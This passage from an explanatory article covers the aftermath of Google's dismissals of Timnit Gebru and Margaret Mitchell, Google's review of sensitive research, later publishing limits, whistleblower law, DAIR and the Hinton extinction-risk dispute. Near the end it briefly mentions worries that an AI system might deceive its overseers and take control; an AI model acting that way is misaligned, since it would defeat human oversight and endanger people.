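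On the same day, nine Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden and including Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker, wrote to Pichai. They raised bias in large language models, corporate influence over AI research, and the lack of diversity at Google. They asked for a plan on each, the company's current policy on reviewing research, and details of its investigation into Gebru's exit. Hahne summarised the letter in *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, published in alphabetworkers, and saw it as a trap for the company. Ignoring the questions would strengthen the argument for Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill to make large companies evaluate certain algorithms, while answering them would mean accepting that Congress could ask. That probably overstates the pressure, since a letter from individual members,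 unlike a subpoena, does not oblige anyone to reply.

### Did the case create a union?

In January 2021 Google employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. MIT Technology Review's conference biography of Gebru credits her firing with starting "a labor movement resulting in the first union" for technology workers at Google.

The timing makes this hard to accept. The union's founders announced it a month after Gebru's exit but had been preparing for longer than that, and organising at Google was older still. VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions* noted that on the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, filed a complaint accusing Google of spying on employees and firing people who were interested in forming a union. Those firings predated her exit. A few days after she left, Hahne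 complained that he had not seen a public statement of support for her from any labour group inside Google.

The union cites Gebru's dismissal as one of the reasons it formed, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. Her case may well have brought members to the union, which Margaret Mitchell joined.

### Mitchell's suspension and firing

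Mitchell openly criticized the firing of Gebru, her co-leader. She wrote a document arguing that racism and sexism were behind it and pinned a link to the document on her Twitter page. In January, after Pichai met the leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that a company that kept alienating Black women could either try to undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you". She also emailed Google to say that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision", according to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*.

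Meanwhile, Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes she had kept in her corporate Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory, sources inside Google told Simonite. Google then locked her out of its systems. On 20 January it said that she had triggered a security system and that it had suspended her. The company said its software had detected her removing large amounts of data and had automatically cut off her access while the company investigated. The Alphabet Workers Union said it was "concerned" that Google was retaliating against her for her activism and her support of Gebru.

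On 19 February, about five weeks after the lockout, Mitchell tweeted, "I'm fired." Google confirmed it. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said a review had found "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". (Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system.) Mitchell's lawyers said in a press release that she had been fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

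Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell herself said Google had locked her out after she used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Neither side disputes that Google suspended and fired Mitchell, and neither claims that she resigned.

Simonite's sources and Google disagree about what Mitchell took and why she lost her job. The sources describe her own notes, while Google describes business documents and other people's private data. These may partly be the same files, since notes about discrimination at work would naturally name colleagues and quote their messages, and a security department could classify them as private data about employees. But that would not account for the business-sensitive documents. Google has not published a list of what it found, so outsiders cannot tell whether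 she copied trade secrets or only a record of her grievances.

Mitchell probably did break a rule, since large companies rarely allow staff to copy work email in bulk to somewhere outside. It is much less clear whether Google would have fired another manager for the same thing. If a security system really flagged her automatically, nobody singled her out at that stage. Five weeks later, however, people she had been embarrassing in public decided to dismiss her. Google has not said how it treated other employees who moved similar files, which one would need to know to judge whether the dismissal was retaliation.

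### The internal review

A few hours before the news of Mitchell's firing, Google told employees that it had finished the review Pichai had promised in December. Axios confirmed that Google did not release the findings, so it is not known whom the reviewers interviewed or whether they thought anyone had done wrong.

Dean apologised to employees, writing that Google "could have and should have handled the situation with more sensitivity". He acknowledged that the company's behaviour had hurt some of its female and Black employees, but did not apologise to Gebru directly, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

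Dean also announced policy changes. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and Google would more than double its employee retention staff. Performance evaluations for vice presidents and above would consider diversity and inclusion, the television station KTVZ reported from CNN's copy of the memo. This last change relates closely to a complaint in Gebru's list email that managers had nothing to gain by hiring more women. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her for asking for things and, after three months of investigation, was promising some of them "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) quoted the tweet.

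The changes to research review are harder to interpret. Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A source at Google later told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts. But a recording of a meeting with research executives, obtained by Reuters, suggested some loosening. Google planned to drop its extra vetting of papers and introduce new procedures to assess projects for risk and help scientists through their reviews. Google could do both by abolishing a separate check at the end and involving lawyers and product managers from the beginning. Researchers would then be less likely to get a sudden order like Kacholia's, though not necessarily freer to write what they wanted.

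The day before, Google had also put its various responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, the vice president who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper in the autumn. Croak, who is Black, had been working on the reliability of Google's services. She would now lead a Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise and report to Dean, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported.

Google met some of the demands in the team's December letter. The reorganisation seems to have removed Kacholia from the team's reporting line, and Google introduced new rules for reviewing papers. Gebru did not return, and in June 2021 Google still said she had resigned. The team had also asked Google to promise that nobody would suffer for supporting her. Two months after the letter, Google fired Mitchell, the team's remaining leader, on grounds it said were unrelated.

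Google said in its defence that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. It portrayed the Ethical AI team as a small and fairly unimportant part of that effort. The numbers may be right, but they don't measure what colleagues valued in the team. One person who had changed products on Gebru and Mitchell's advice told Simonite that they had learned the most from "the most critical voices". Even some employees who thought Gebru had behaved badly felt that the company had handled her clumsily. *Google Revamps Research Protocols After Demands From Woke AI Staff* (2021), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, treated the new rules as a concession to activists.

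### What Google lost

David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google, and some other employees publicly resigned over its treatment of Gebru. Bengio left after 14 years and joined Apple. He may have had several reasons for leaving. He had publicly supported Gebru, but he had also lost his ethics researchers when Croak was appointed.

The organisers of FAccT ended Google's sponsorship of the conference. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies how AI affects society, refused $60,000 in Google funding because of how the company had treated its Ethical AI team. He had applied in December 2020 because he considered the team a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do.

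Google also lost its partnership with HBCU 20x20, a job network for students of historically Black colleges, which in late December advised students not to work at the company. The network's founder said that Google kept pushing out and disrespecting Black people. This loss was less directly linked to Gebru. It came just after April Christina Curley, a former Google recruiter, published her own account of discrimination, which seems to have been the immediate cause.

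None of this mattered much financially to a company of Google's size, but it did hurt Google's reputation among the people it wanted to hire. In May 2021, Dean acknowledged to the technology site CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Most of the interview promoted the company's annual developer conference, where Google announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

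## What the case meant for researchers inside AI companies

Google also interfered with other papers around this time. According to three employees, it introduced the sensitive-topics review in June 2020, in addition to its standard screening for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters revealed the review three weeks after Gebru left, in a report that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

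### Papers that Google changed

Google researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on any of dozens of subjects, such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Looking for such bias is a large part of what an ethics team would be expected to do.

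Reuters identified three AI papers that Google had asked authors to soften. One was about recommendation software, the kind that picks videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide "from the real challenges". The authors then removed every reference to Google products. In their draft, they had raised concerns that such software could spread disinformation, discriminate and polarise politics. In the published version, they wrote that it could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In another paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

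"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google was building similar models. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the paper.

In February 2021 one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes his email, which Reuters saw. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also made the authors delete references to Google technology and the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no objection to the subject, but that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.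 That could explain why the lawyers removed "breach", another word on Carlini's list, but it less clearly explains why they changed "concerns".

Google defended its approach on an internal web page, arguing that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Dean pointed out that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI over the previous year. But he told staff in February that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

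Three papers is a small number compared with 200, but Reuters could only find cases that insiders were willing to discuss. All three came out, so Google treated them better than it treated "Stochastic Parrots". The recommendation paper is the most troubling, because readers of the published version could not have known that the researchers had started with a much darker view. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through the same review.

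### Can company researchers be independent?

Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, thinks companies will not tolerate research or protest that threatens their income. "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out," she told *Fast Company* in 2023. At Google she had campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, Google told her in 2019 that to stay she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute. Google says she chose to leave.

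The computer scientist Rediet Abebe told VentureBeat that one person might manage to keep funding separate from research, but that if many people took money from the same source, there would be "a communal shift toward work that is serving that funding institution". Such a shift could happen without anyone losing a job. *Politics by Automatic Means*, an academic critique of AI ethics at work, concludes that the public can hold AI companies to account only from outside, because companies that write and apply their own ethical rules have a conflict of interest.

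Researchers inside AI companies can publish criticism of their employer's technology. Gender Shades reported poor results for a product from Microsoft, Gebru's employer at the time. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm, as Fortune (2020) noted, although GPT-3 was then the company's only commercial product. But researchers depend on managers to keep allowing such criticism, and Gebru found Microsoft and Google very different in this respect.

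In the 2021 MIT Sloan article *Ex-Google researcher*, Brown reported that Gebru was not against working for AI companies but wanted legal protection for researchers who did. Gebru also argued that companies that pay for expensive research gain the power to censor it.

Others thought that safeguards could make company research trustworthy. In April 2021, seventeen authors, including the editors of the journal *AI and Ethics*, responded to the Google dismissals in *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community* (Ebell, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposed collective action to support researchers, especially those from marginalised groups, who may find it harder to speak out. Safeguards discussed that spring included disclosing who had vetted a paper and protecting whistleblowers. Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, said in an article reposted by Low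 (2021) that the machine learning community had not been "very open about conflicts of interest" arising from industry's part in research. VentureBeat reported that the Google Walkout group went further and urged conferences to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited.

If the recommendation paper had disclosed that a manager reviewed its tone, readers would have known to read its cheerful passages with care. Disclosure would have done little for "Stochastic Parrots", because a note cannot appear in a paper that a company withdraws. A ban on papers edited by lawyers seems too blunt. Lawyers sometimes have good reasons to intervene, such as protecting the personal data of people in a dataset, and a ban might have kept Carlini's findings out of a conference.

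Google claimed the right to decide what appeared under its name. This was reasonable for an employer, and Google did give its researchers the option of letting the paper appear without them. But Kacholia wanted the researchers' names removed, which goes further than removing the company's. Readers would have credited the work to the remaining authors and not known that people inside Google shared the paper's concerns.

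A company can also defend internal review by arguing that it catches mistakes. Dean told staff in February 2021 that Google wanted research on AI's environmental impact, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", meaning the 284-tonne estimate. If Google's staff already had the corrected figures in November 2020, they would have shared them with Gebru in a normal review.

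The best argument for working inside a company is that insiders can change products. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued that ethics teams were valuable because they had access to both company databases and senior executives, while companies generally dismissed criticism from outside. Gebru and Mitchell's team brought about the change to Smart Reply and the adoption of Model Cards. These were real improvements, but neither required Google to give up an important source of revenue, so they do not show that the team could have stopped or delayed a product that Google badly wanted.

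### Later publication limits and resignations

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another Google researcher, left in 2023 after a dispute over a paper arguing that it was probably impossible to secure the training data of a large language model. He and his co-authors later published the version they wanted.

Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, in the same year. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted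 in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Unlike the limits of 2020, these were mainly Google's attempt to avoid helping competitors. A six-month delay does more to protect a commercial lead than to hide a scandal. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that, according to researchers, the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. Carlini and Mitchell had made a similar complaint. The lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so it was not only hiding its own faults.

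In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, the protein research that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper presented this as an overhaul of the lab's research strategy. Reassigning scientists affects what they will have to publish, although it does not censor them.

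OpenAI has also lost people over limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on preparing for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that its limits had become too much for him. He added that some limits were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's.

The most detailed recent account of a resignation from Google concerns military contracts, not publishing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), research scientist Alex Turner describes trying to stop the company from selling AI to the Pentagon without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He organised a petition to Dean that about 250 colleagues signed, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to two senior policy staff. As far as Turner knows, they never evaluated the proposal. In April 2026 the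 press reported that Google had signed a deal allowing "any lawful government purpose", and Turner left.

Turner's experience is a useful comparison with Gebru's, though he asks readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations because nobody can check them. He criticised the prospective deal in a large internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues marked one of his messages with a heart. He describes no punishment for objecting, but he could not change the decision. He concludes that people should stop believing that "a seat at the table works". His essay also includes a partial counterexample, a Bloomberg report that Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review.

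Turner describes Dean as the executive who did the most. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon, while Google stayed silent. By August 2026 he had left Google to launch a start-up, and Turner knows of no public evidence that he left because of the military deal.

### Would whistleblower law have protected Gebru?

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, told VentureBeat in 2021 that whistleblower protection would become essential if companies hired the most talented researchers and then "effectively muzzled" them. Gebru had asked about such protection two days before her employment ended. *Timnit Gebru, Google, and institutional discrimination in AI* (2021), from the Institute for the Future of Work, noted that this protection was limited in the United States. Whistleblower laws typically cover people who report violations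 of the law or a specific danger to the public, whereas "Stochastic Parrots" reviewed published research.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop the largest AI models. It would not have covered Gebru, for several reasons:

- The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times fewer.
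- It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
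- They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The law does not give them a right to publish.

Google's current models are far larger, so the first condition would matter less today. But the law still would not cover a Google researcher who wrote about biased training text or the energy use of language models.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect workers who report security lapses, violations of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, to Congress or within the company. The bill would probably not have helped Gebru either. She might have argued that automated extremist propaganda was a danger of this kind, but her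 paper described what might go wrong with a whole class of models, and she did not accuse Google of a particular failure.

Older employment law may fit her case better. Federal and California law forbid employers to punish someone for opposing discrimination, and Kacholia cited Gebru's list email, which complained about how Google treated women, as a reason for ending her employment immediately. Gebru would have had to show that Google ended her employment because of the complaints themselves, while Google could have answered that it objected to a manager telling staff to stop their diversity work. Such a claim would not have protected the paper either. Google would have had to promise its researchers something like a professor's academic freedom to do that, as the petition and the Ethical AI team had demanded.

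### DAIR as an alternative

In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, which helps people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, DAIR started with about $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In late 2020, Google Search brought in that much revenue in under 20 minutes.

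DAIR can publish without a technology company's permission, but it depends on donors. Abebe's argument about communal shifts also applies to foundations, though they have less to gain from AI sales. Gebru told *Scientific American* in June 2026 that research needed funding from sources other than corporations or the military.

She accepts that DAIR has to work with small budgets and sees this partly as an advantage, because "the constraints breed innovation." In the same interview she praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving languages and runs its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices.

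This works for some kinds of research. "Stochastic Parrots" required no experiments or access to Google's systems, so DAIR could have produced it. But an institute of this size cannot train a model to rival Google's or inspect a company's private data to see how a product treats its users. The disputed carbon estimate shows what outsiders can get wrong when only the company has the details.

Few researchers could follow Gebru's example. She was already well known when she left Google, and the dispute made her famous. In September 2026 she received the Right Livelihood Award "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), and she can publish her memoir without asking a former employer to review it. Even so, AIWI records that she suffered anonymous abuse online after she left. A junior researcher who lost a job over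 a paper would face some of the same harms, with much less chance of raising millions of dollars.

### Hinton and the dispute over extinction risk

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to warn that AI might become more intelligent than people and destroy humanity. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru, he replied that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and added, "I think it's easier to voice your concerns if you leave the company first."

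Fortune (2023) reported that Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. In the same story, as carried by Courthouse News, she called it a "privilege" to be able to overlook the harms AI was already doing. Whittaker told Fast Company that the existing harms could well be existential for the people who suffered them. She also disagreed with Hinton about leaving. She thought it might be easier to speak from outside, but that workers had more power while they could still refuse, together, to do the work.

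Hinton was right that human extinction would be worse than the harms described in "Stochastic Parrots". That does not make those harms less urgent, since they were already happening, and a government can regulate biased software while it prepares for something worse. Whittaker replied that there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", but a system could be dangerous without being conscious if it were capable enough and pursued the wrong goal.

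The criticism of Hinton's silence is stronger. Gebru had tried to raise her concerns from inside the company, and a senior colleague's support might have helped. Hinton also concedes much of what Whittaker says about companies, because his remark about leaving first implies that an employee cannot speak quite freely.

Gebru still does not share Hinton's view. In October 2026, on Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that warnings of extinction were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, technology executives advertise faulty products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and then lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing laws.

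Companies have an interest in shaping regulation, and a frightening description of a product can also advertise its power. But a warning may be correct even if an executive repeats it for selfish reasons. The argument also fits Hinton poorly, since he quit Google before issuing his warning, though Whittaker pointed out that he had investments in AI start-ups.

The two camps overlap more than the 2023 exchange suggests. Turner worries that an AI system might deceive its overseers and try to take control, yet he left Google over weapons and surveillance, which are also concerns about how powerful institutions use AI now. But lawmakers have treated the two kinds of concern unequally. California's SB 53 protects an employee who reports that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not one who reports that it is biased against women.
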